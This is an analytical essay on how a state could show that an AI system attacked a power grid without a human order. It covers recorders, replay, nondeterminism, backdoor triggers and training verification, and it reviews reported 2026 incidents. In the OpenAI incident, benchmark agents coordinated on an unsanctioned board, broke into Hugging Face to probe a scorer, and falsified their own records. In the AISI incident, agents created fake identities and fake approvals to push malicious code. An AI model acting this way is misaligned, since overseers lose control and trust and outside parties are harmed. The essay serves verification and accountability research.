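Separating the two devices resolves State A's dilemma if the AI defeated the interlock by itself and a sealed recorder covered all its inputs. State A would then have real evidence that no open order reached the AI. If the AI reads many web pages, emails and reports, State A would still find it hard to show that none of them contained a hidden order.

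### AI systems that were never enrolled

Showing that the record is complete does not help if the attack came from a system with no recorder. State A might enrol its official cyber-defence AI, keep a faultless log, and run the attack from a second, unrecorded copy in another building. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared computers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres as a separate problem from undeclared work in known ones. Its suggestions include tracking random samples of AI chips from factory to destruction, so that a state can't secretly collect a large number, and building chips that block forbidden work wherever they are. Such chips would contain a kind of interlock, but the paper acknowledges major technical challenges in protecting them from tampering.

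The paper is about computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, and it suggests inspectors might exempt people who own only a few chips. That makes sense for rules on training large models. But running a copy of an AI to attack a power grid might take only a few servers, so State A could hide the copy without breaking those rules.

State B has traced the intrusion to a particular part of State A's military network, so it can ask whether the attacking machine was on the list of enrolled systems that State A deposited with the notary. If the machine wasn't listed, the official AI's log is irrelevant to who ordered the attack. If it was listed, a second AI might still have controlled it from elsewhere, but those instructions should appear among the recorded inputs. State A can make its answer more convincing by enrolling whole networks, so that an unlisted machine can't send anything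 out without going through a recorder.

### Making a hidden order harder to conceal

It is much easier to show that no order is missing when an AI has few input routes. A drone may have a radio, a maintenance port and a few sensors. Engineers could put a recorder on the radio and the port, seal the port before take-off, and save the sensor data. A cyber-defence AI that exchanges data with hundreds of other systems has far more routes, and any of them could carry an instruction. State A would have a stronger claim if it gave the AI one command channel and rejected commands from every other source, though the AI might still respond to instructions it found in ordinary data.

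Seals and inspections help show that nobody added another route. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident enclosures, with inspectors routinely opening a random sample. A random sample might well miss the one enclosure that State A had secretly opened. After an attack, though, inspectors could go straight to the machine that carried it out and would find the broken seal unless State A had repaired it. Continuous camera coverage, with hashes of the footage sent to State C, would make such a repair harder. If the recorder sent hashes to several outside witnesses every minute, State A could not switch it off before the attack without all of them noticing.

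People may provide evidence that recorders cannot. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work as three ways to detect violations without new technology. They caution that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. If, for illustration, each accomplice had an independent 5% chance of talking within a year, State B would have a 14% chance of hearing about an order in that time if three people knew of it, and a 79% chance if thirty did.

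State A could raise those odds against itself by requiring more people for each order. American Minuteman missile crews need two officers, who both check the launch order and turn keys too far apart for one person to reach. If State A's AI accepted orders only from two officers at separate consoles, a colonel would need an accomplice or a way around the rule. State B would also have more people to interview, but a defector who comes forward after eleven months is little help to a government that must decide within hours.

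Intercepted messages could arrive in time. State A doesn't know which of its telephone calls State B has recorded, so a specific denial is risky if it is false. If State A says that nobody gave the AI any instruction between 20:00 and 02:14, and State B has a recording of the colonel telling an operator to enter one at 01:50, State B has evidence of both the order and the lie. An innocent government risks less by making such a denial, so State B has some reason to take it seriously.

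However, State B may keep the recording secret because publishing it would show State A which lines are tapped. If it does publish, State C may be unable to tell whether the recording is real. State B's failure to hear an order counts in State A's favour only if State B would normally expect to pick one up. It might if the colonel used a military radio channel that State B has monitored for years, but probably not if the colonel gave the order in person.

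## Re-running the AI to see why it attacked

State A will struggle to prove that no order is missing from its record, but it can try to show that the AI could have attacked without one. It could load the model that ran on the night of the blackout, give it the recorded inputs again and see whether it attacks. Engineers call this replay. If the model disables the substation again and none of the inputs is an order, State B no longer needs a hidden order to explain the blackout.

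Replay also tests whether the record is complete. Suppose the colonel did order the attack at 01:50, and State A deleted the entry before the next deposit. If the AI attacked only because of the order, it won't attack when State A replays the remaining inputs, and State B will know that something is missing. If the AI attacks anyway, there may still have been an order, but the blackout did not depend on it.

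### What to deposit, and where to run the test

State A must not be able to choose the model after the attack. Otherwise it could train a new model overnight to attack when given the recorded inputs, then claim that this model carried out the attack. The notary in State C therefore needs several hashes before any attack happens.

| What State A deposits | How State A could cheat without it |
|---|---|
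| Hash of the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves | Present a model that it trained after the attack |
| Hashes of the software and its settings, including chip type and numerical precision | Try different settings until the model attacks |
| Hashes of all inputs, including standing instructions and stored memory | Remove the order, or add a provocation |
| Hashes of what the AI's tools returned, such as network scans | Invent a scan that makes the substation look hostile |
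| The random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices | Try different seeds until one produces the attack |

State A can deposit the weights and software once per version, but it has to deposit the inputs and tool results every few minutes. The seed should come from outside State A, perhaps from the notary's broadcast random numbers. Otherwise, a government planning an attack could test seeds in advance until it found one that makes the model attack, even if only one seed in 10,000 does.

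Auditors often overlook numerical settings. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on whether AI fairness audits are repeatable, notes that New York City's rules for bias audits and US guidance for banks do not mention numerical precision. It also argues that the auditor should choose which configurations to test, because an audit based on the audited party's list certifies only the configurations that party chose. State B should likewise insist on choosing the configurations when the AI is re-run.

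Stored memory matters to a re-run because the order to attack may not be in the messages from that night. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how a dormant instruction could sit in an agent's memory, plugins or tool descriptions until a later message activated it. This could happen even if nobody had tampered with the model's weights.

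The test has to run somewhere that lets State B trust the result and State A keep its model secret. Cankaya and colleagues describe a separate computing cluster that could process the original data without showing them to the inspecting party, but leave the replay procedure to other researchers. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which the system software issues a certificate for the logged weights and data. Inspectors later test the certificate on a trusted cluster or on chips that keep their contents secret.

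In the blackout case, State C might provide a building with no outside connections. State A would bring the model, and the notary would check its hash. Engineers from both states would watch the re-run, and only the result would leave the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Re-running the model for one night should take far less hardware than re-running a model's training, but the building would still have to be ready before the attack.

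The AI must not be able to attack a real grid during the test, so the software would return the recorded tool results instead of running the tools. This works as long as the AI makes the same requests as before. If it scans a different server, investigators will have no recorded result and will have to simulate one.

### Replay with ordinary software

Replay already works well for conventional programs. In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010) built a system that combines replay with PeerReview's signed logs, and tested it on cheating in the multiplayer shooting game Counterstrike.

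1. The players agree on a copy of the operating system and the game. Each runs it in a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer.
2. The virtual machine logs every network message and gives the other players signed hashes of the log, as PeerReview does.
3. The virtual machine also records anything the game could not have calculated for itself, such as keystrokes and clock readings, and the exact point at which each arrived.
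4. To audit a player, another player feeds the recorded events into the agreed copy. If the copy sends different messages, the audited machine did not run the agreed software correctly.

The auditor does not have to trust the recorder on the cheat's computer. If a player fires 40 shots with 30 rounds of ammunition, no false log can hide it, because no inputs to the agreed game could produce that result. This is an advantage over attestation, which depends on a key staying secret inside a chip in the suspect's building.

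Haeberlen and colleagues examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that the system would detect all of them in their existing form, and four of them however a programmer rebuilt them. In live tests of four cheats, the cheating player failed the audit each time and the honest players passed. Recording reduced the game's frame rate by 13%, from 158 to 137 frames a second, and produced 148 megabytes of compressed log an hour. Replaying a 37-minute log took 33 minutes. At that speed, replaying the period from 23:05 to 02:14 would take almost three hours, which is most of the time State B has.

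The system can't detect bugs in the agreed software, because the copy repeats them. That is a weakness for gamers, but it helps State A. If version 12 of State A's defence model has a fault that leads it to attack power grids, a faithful replay should reproduce the attack.

Like PeerReview, the system can't verify that local inputs are real. A player could cheat by running an aiming program outside the virtual machine and feeding in its output as mouse movements. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keyboards that sign each keystroke. State A could exploit the same weakness by searching for harmless-looking inputs that make its model attack, then feeding them in when it wants the attack to happen. The replay would succeed, and State B would see no order to attack.

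### Why an AI model may not repeat itself

The prototype could replay software only on a single processor core, but large AI models run on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Suppose State A's AI is a language model that writes commands one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token partly at random, and those random choices can be reproduced if the seed was recorded. But its output can vary even when it always picks the most likely token.

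Re-running the AI can produce a different output because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such additions. A tiny difference can turn "block" into "disable" if the model gave the two words almost equal probabilities, and the rest of the output can then change too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

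In a test by the AI lab Thinking Machines, a large model called Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different outputs to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, although it always picked the likeliest token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites this result. The lab investigated the cause in its 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the post's main finding that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with how busy the servers are. A different batch size can change the order in which a server adds numbers when it runs the model.

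Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the low-level programs so that they always add numbers in the same order. According to a forum thread about *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the modified software gave the same output each time, but took 42 seconds on a task that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another widely used system adopted the method.

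Exact replay may no longer require slower software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can already reproduce modern systems' results to the last bit if it knows the key factors that affect the arithmetic. The work is partly intended for agreements between rival nations, where one side might dismiss a suspicious output as numerical noise. If the result holds for State A's equipment, State A would only have to record those factors, and it would have little excuse for a replay that didn't match.

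### Checking who wrote the commands

Suppose State A presents the 300 tokens of commands that shut down the substation, and State B wants to know whether the deposited model or an officer wrote them. A verifier can feed the model the recorded commands, instead of letting it write freely, and check at each position whether its internal calculations or its choice of token agree with the record. That way, an early rounding difference can't spoil the rest of the comparison.

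*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares internal calculations. For every 32 tokens, its software stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using this method while training a model across computers that its developers did not trust, and reports that the checks are up to 100 times faster than generating the original text.

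TOPLOC made no errors in tests by Ong and colleagues, which included swapped models and altered instructions. When they re-ran the same model on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 values disagreed. When they added a hidden instruction, even one as short as telling the model to praise tacos, at least 67 did. If State A had deposited such fingerprints during the night, it could not easily delete "disable the Northport substation" from the AI's instructions the next morning without being detected. But Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt and slight retraining of the model are much harder to detect. An order hidden in the wording of a maintenance report might be such a small change.

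Karvonen and colleagues point out a more basic weakness, which is that fingerprints show that the model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it. An officer could write the attack commands, run them through the model and get perfect fingerprints. Their own method gives the verifier the random seed used to generate the text, so that the verifier can check the choice of each token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method needed only 300 tokens to detect a model compressed to save memory, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation.

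A 98% match is good evidence about which model State A was running, but weaker evidence about one decision, because about six of the 300 tokens could differ without tampering. A single token replaced by an officer would stand out if the model had given the original a much higher probability, but it could pass as noise if the two probabilities were almost equal. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that a common low-precision number format leaves a margin of error that attackers can exploit. If the attack depended on one word, State B should ask for an exact replay.

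State A could in principle avoid the joint test with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data in it, but this would be too slow because State B has to decide within hours. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 days for one stage of the work and 18 days for another, for a 2,000-token output from a fairly small model.

### Removing one suspect message

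Suppose an exact replay reproduces the attack, but State B suspects that a maintenance report from 01:48 contained a coded order. Investigators can run the AI again with and without the report, using a new random seed for each run. The AI attacks in 31 of 100 runs with the report and in 29 of 100 without it.

The 29 attacks are the more useful result for State A because they show that the model attacks fairly often even without the report. If the runs are independent, the true rate is probably between about 21% and 39%. State B can therefore explain the blackout without the report.

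The difference between 31 and 29 is weak evidence of an effect, because chance alone often produces a gap of two. With 100 runs of each kind, the results are compatible with the report raising the attack rate by about 15 percentage points or lowering it by about 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points, investigators would need roughly 8,200 runs of each kind. If each run took two minutes, all the runs would take about 23 days on one server, or about five and a half hours on a hundred.

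Even a real two-point difference wouldn't show that the report was an order, since removing any message might shift the rate slightly. Investigators should also remove some harmless messages of similar length and compare the results. State A can add that an order which raises the chance of an attack from 29% to 31% would be useless to the colonel, because an officer who wanted a blackout at 02:14 would need a signal that worked nearly every time.

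If the AI had attacked in 94 runs with the report and in none without it, State B would have good reason to treat the report as an order. It would still need to find out who sent the report, because an intruder could have planted it.

With thousands of messages, investigators could remove half at a time and, if a single message caused the attack, find it among 1,024 in about ten rounds. But the test can miss the cause if more than one message carried a signal. If the maintenance report and a weather bulletin both did, the AI would still attack when either one was removed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a model's hidden behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*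 (2026) cites evidence that one model can have several triggers.

The signal might be a background detail rather than a message. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that became harmful when the current year appeared in their instructions. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents to carry out a hidden task if the user's location was, for example, Reykjavik. Investigators should therefore also vary the date, location and other background details.

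### Hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor, behaves normally until it receives a particular input. State A could train its AI to attack State B's grid when a report contained a certain phrase. The colonel would then send a routine report about cooling fans that included the phrase at 01:48, and the record would contain only that report.

State B may be unable to find such a trigger, however thoroughly it tests the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The paper's first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. The attacker hides a digital signature in a small change to the input, and the altered classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer when the signature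 is valid. If signatures are unforgeable, nobody without the key can feasibly find any input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Someone who has seen several triggers still can't make a new one.

That proof applies only when the examiner can run the classifier but not look inside it. The second construction also defeats an examiner who has the full model and its training data, but it works only for certain training methods. One is random Fourier features, in which the software draws random numbers and then learns how to combine them. A dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect this tampering, assuming that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard to solve. They proved a similar result for a simple type of neural network, under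 a different assumption.

Neither proof directly covers a language model that controls a cyber-defence system. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the full-access result to neural networks that their trainers have scrambled to hide how they work. It assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of scrambling, is possible. The paper also shows how to apply the ideas to language models. State B could refuse to accept a scrambled model as evidence.

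*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging for State B. It considers triggers that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Training on those labels teaches the model to recognise the trigger, so an examiner with the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn to recognise it too. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no trigger that both worked for the attacker and was impossible to reconstruct.

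State A has more options than the attacker in that proof because it controls the weights and the randomness of training. Kaneko acknowledges that other researchers have used both to plant triggers that resist reconstruction. The blackout would also give State B only one example to learn from.

Practical detection of hidden triggers is improving but remains patchy. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model that responded to the marker "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found internal signals that reliably appeared when models received a trigger. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, which only made the models switch from English to French or German.

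Hidden triggers are a much greater threat to inspections before an attack than to a replay with complete inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an examiner can't find the trigger by searching, but if the colonel used one on the night of the attack, the recorded inputs include it. Removing it should stop the attack in the replay, unless another input also carries the signal. State B can then see that the AI attacks only when the report about cooling fans is present, even if it doesn't understand how the trigger works.

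### The AI's stated reasons

The record may include the AI's own explanation for the attack. Suppose that just before attacking it wrote, "The intruder's servers depend on this substation. Cutting power will end the intrusion." State A would quote this, but it may not give the real cause. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a military system whose logs and confirmations all look correct while its internal reasoning moves towards a pre-emptive strike. It adds that attempts to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings have not yet produced findings widely accepted in the field.

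Investigators can partly test the AI's stated reason by re-running the AI with the sentence about the intruder's servers deleted, or with the recorded scan changed so that the servers no longer depend on the substation. If the AI still attacks just as often, the stated reason was probably not necessary for the attack. If the attacks stop, the stated reason becomes more credible, though a trained-in rule such as "cut the intruder's power" would produce the same result.

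### Depositing the training records

A replay can't rule out that State A deliberately trained the model to attack, because such a model would attack again even if the night's inputs contained no order or trigger. State A therefore also has to show how it trained the model. It can't simply repeat the training and compare the weights. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, and both are valid.

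*SciCheck* proposes checking the training in pieces. The trainer first posts a plan covering the data, the model's design and the training procedure. During training, the trainer uses hash trees to commit to regular snapshots of the model. A verifier later picks some short stretches of training to repeat, starting each from one snapshot and checking whether the result is close enough to the next. If State A had secretly added exercises in attacking power grids, training on the declared data should not lead from one snapshot to the next.

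Spot checks can miss a short burst of secret training. If State A hid the attack exercises in ten of 10,000 stretches of training, 100 random checks would have only about a 10% chance of catching one. The verifier also has to allow for rounding errors, which *Trusting What You Cannot See* found grow with the length of the stretch, and a dishonest trainer might make small changes within that allowance. State B should concentrate its checks on the final stages of training, when State A adapted the model for military use. A complete re-run of those stages may be feasible.

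The random numbers used in training need protection too, since Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction plants a backdoor by tampering only with them, leaving the data and procedure correct. They suggest that the verifier supply the numbers, that the trainer prove they were chosen properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. State C could run one of those servers. These protections have to be applied during training, perhaps years before the blackout, so State A can't add them to an existing model after an attack.

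Training records can also incriminate State A. If the declared data include exercises that rewarded the AI for blacking out foreign cities, State B will find them. If they include only a scoring rule that rewarded ending intrusions quickly, investigators could train a copy with a corrected rule and replay the night of the attack. If the original attacked in 29% of runs and the corrected copy in none, that would be strong evidence that the scoring rule caused the attack, though not that the trainers intended it.

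## Records published after unordered AI attacks in 2026

No government is known to have replayed a military AI after a real attack, or to have deposited the records needed to do so. But in July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders in two separate sets of tests, apparently without orders, and the organisations running the tests published accounts of the attacks. One was OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and the other was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Both had kept their logs for reasons other than convincing a rival, so the cases suggest what an accused state could prove with the records it would probably have anyway.

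### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In its benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve data as proof. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed or reduced the models' usual guardrails for the test. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

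ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the specified way. An agent with one of these impossible tasks found a place where other agents could read its messages and asked for help there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board, which OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

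The agents had already worked out how to produce the required data without solving their tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the data.

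### What OpenAI had told the agents

The instructions said to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. This is good evidence that OpenAI gave no instruction or permission that covered the attack. The agents' written reasoning also supports this conclusion. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, although they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

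OpenAI had received a warning, though. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository they were using to exchange messages. Their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, and approved a restart on 7 July. A careless restart isn't an order to attack, but if State A's AI had broken out of its limits two weeks before the blackout and a commander had restarted it, State B would ask whether the commander hoped it would break out again.

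The agents also received many instructions that no human had written. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with it. Agents told each other to hold or go ahead, and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 published public keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated these messages as instructions.

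A military log could contain similar entries. If State B found a validly signed "GO" from 01:50, it would assume that an officer had sent it. State A should therefore label each key in the list of trusted keys it deposits as belonging to a person or a machine.

### Who chose the evidence

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths as 37 and 91 pages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company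 brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. One covered the prompts and instructions the agents had received, but none covered what OpenAI's staff had said to each other. The agreed dates, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems afterwards. The investigators also agreed not to examine how training had produced this behaviour.

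OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285, which it said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, found by a text search for agents that had used the main message board. The second set is better evidence because a simple, published search rule leaves less room to pick convenient transcripts. But the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to trust that it had run the search as described.

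The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators developed their own method, which they call reasonably well validated. Approximate times are good enough for an attack that lasted days, but in the blackout case, an error of half an hour could wrongly place the colonel's 01:50 order after the attack.

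To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they put their actual coverage at a bit over 90%.

A random sample of 100 messages is enough to describe how the agents behaved as a group, but it is weak evidence that no order was missed. The board held about 63,000 text messages, so if one had been a human order, the sample would have had about a 1 in 630 chance of including it. The estimate also covers only messages between agents. Nobody measured how completely the records captured what OpenAI's staff had told the agents.

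On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software repository, which it says erased the messages agents had left there. This was a sensible repair after a security breach. But if State A wiped a server the day before its AI was due to return to service, State B would suspect it of destroying an order, unless State A had kept a copy and already deposited the copy's hash.

The main evidence that the surviving transcripts are genuine is that OpenAI said it had not redacted them and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. The number of transcripts is some further evidence. To hide a human order, a forger would have had to make about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, agree with each other, with the message board and with Hugging Face's logs. A government with a capable AI could automate much of that work, but it would still have to match the logs held by the victim.

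### An explanation without a replay

The investigators could not re-run the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal model, which OpenAI had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. The explanation for the attack therefore depends on what the agents wrote while carrying it out.

This material was far too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents analyse it. The agents classified 100 of the agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 25 as following an assignment from another agent. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications in detail.

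Most of the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attackers. Semafor reports that one analysis agent failed to identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but could not rule it out. State B would be unlikely to accept an analysis by a copy of the AI that had just blacked out its grid, and would want to use its own model.

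METR has since called for more access in serious cases. It wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigations, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### When an AI falsifies its own record

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The cases they found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

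Suppose State A's log records its AI scanning a mail server at 02:11, but State B's network data show the AI already inside a substation's controls at that time. State B would normally conclude that State A had doctored the log. After the Hugging Face attack, it also has to consider that the AI wrote the false entry. State A's equipment would have signed, hashed and deposited that entry on schedule, like any true one, so an innocent government could appear to have forged it.

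A guilty government could blame its AI for every discrepancy that State B finds. State A would be more believable if it reported the discrepancies first, using a record that the AI could not reach, such as a tap on the network cable. If the tap matches State B's data and only the AI's own log is wrong, the AI is more likely than State A's officers to have falsified the log. Officers who wanted to deceive State B would have had little reason to falsify one record and then hand over another that exposed it.

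Investigators could also learn from rerunning the deposited model on the night's inputs. If the model writes the same false entry again, State B can explain the entry without assuming that an officer was dishonest. If the model never writes it, State B has good reason to suspect that an officer was dishonest.

### Reactions to the investigation

Some readers thought OpenAI had restricted the investigators too much. On the LessWrong forum, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to the narrow dates, the fixed questions, the lack of access to the main model and the use of a participant in the attack as an analyst. Another wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The second commenter praised the investigators' work but wanted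 them to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the US transport accident agency, gets after a crash.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators state at the start of the report that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

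That opening statement might also be useful to State A. An inspector from State C could agree not to publish military secrets but keep the right to say whether the omissions matter. State B would then rely on the inspector's honesty instead of State A's.

ChinaTalk notes that both reports came out in Chinese translation, so Chinese readers could judge the evidence for themselves. The science ministry's newspaper repeated the finding that nobody ordered the attack. That finding also suited state-led channels on the social network Weibo, which were promoting a hashtag about OpenAI losing control of its model.

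Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said in July that disclosures about AI incidents must separate confirmed facts from speculation and from claims that still lack evidence, because AI now makes it easy to produce professional-looking technical analysis that may be wrong. At the end of August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel linked to the state broadcaster, objected to letting an American company define what counts as safe. Its commentary was about Anthropic, not evidence, but a government that shares this view is unlikely to accept an American company's judgment of what counts as proof.

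### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The British case is closer to State A's because a government body was running the agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

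In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI's instructions were looser than OpenAI's. The technical report, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, acknowledges that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what not to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable without going beyond the intended task. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In *Incident Report*, a blog post about the technical report, Willison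 (2026) calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.

AISI gave the agents access to the internet, but a human tester with the same instructions would surely have understood that this did not include permission to deceive strangers. AISI says it never instructed the agents to deceive anyone, and some of them went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it as intended. The attacks were therefore probably unordered. But a military that gave instructions like these would have a weaker defence than OpenAI, because it could not show that its AI had received a restriction and ignored it.

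AISI's disclosure is fairly thorough about what the agents did. The Record reports that AISI reviewed all 122 runs, more than 212,000 messages in total, so nobody had to choose which runs to examine. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, but it can't confirm what AISI had told the agents. AISI planned an independent review by METR but had not settled the review's scope when it published the disclosure.

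AISI also could not say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and called the evidence mixed. State A might similarly claim that its AI mistook a live grid for an exercise. That would explain the blackout without an order, but State A would need to find signs of the mistake in the AI's inputs or reasoning.

The British incident also suggests that an AI might invent an approval. A diagram from the technical report, reproduced by Willison, shows an agent leaving a fake automated message that tells other AI agents its code already has approval. The agent then uses a second account it created to endorse the code, posing as an independent reviewer. If State A's AI posted "approved, proceed" where the state's other systems could read it, the log would contain a permission that no officer had given, and only the missing signature would show that it was fake.

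### Both cases against the six premises

| Premise | Hugging Face attack | AISI tests |
|---|---|---|
| The record is genuine | Fairly likely, but OpenAI vouches for it and agents falsified parts | Fairly likely; AISI vouches for it and GitHub confirms some actions |
| No order is missing | Weak: a bit over 90% of board activity, and no estimate for staff instructions | Weak: AISI reviewed every run, but no outsider has looked for other instructions |
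| Nothing in it amounts to an order | Strong: the instructions restricted the agents to one vulnerability | Moderate: no instruction to deceive, but no explicit ban |
| It explains the act without an order | Fairly strong: detailed reasoning, but no replay | Moderate: a hard task and open internet access, with doubts about what the agents believed |
| The disclosure is fair | Mixed: outsiders saw a lot, but OpenAI supplied the data and set limits | Uncertain until an outsider reviews it |
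| A rival has reason to believe it | Hardly tested | Hardly tested |

Both denials are believable mainly because nobody had much reason to suspect an order. OpenAI had little to gain from hacking Hugging Face, and AISI had even less to gain from tricking a volunteer programmer. Pinsent Masons reports, however, that some commentators wondered whether incidents like these were stunts to show off the developers' new tools. The published records can't completely rule this out, since a company that wanted a stunt could have set up a risky test and waited. State A's military would face much stronger suspicion, because armed forces plan how to disable a rival's power grid.

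If a British military cyber unit had been running AISI's agents and the maintainer had worked for a Russian grid operator, Russian officials would probably have read the same report as a cover story. They would have seen the missing prohibition as permission and the fake identities as ordinary espionage.

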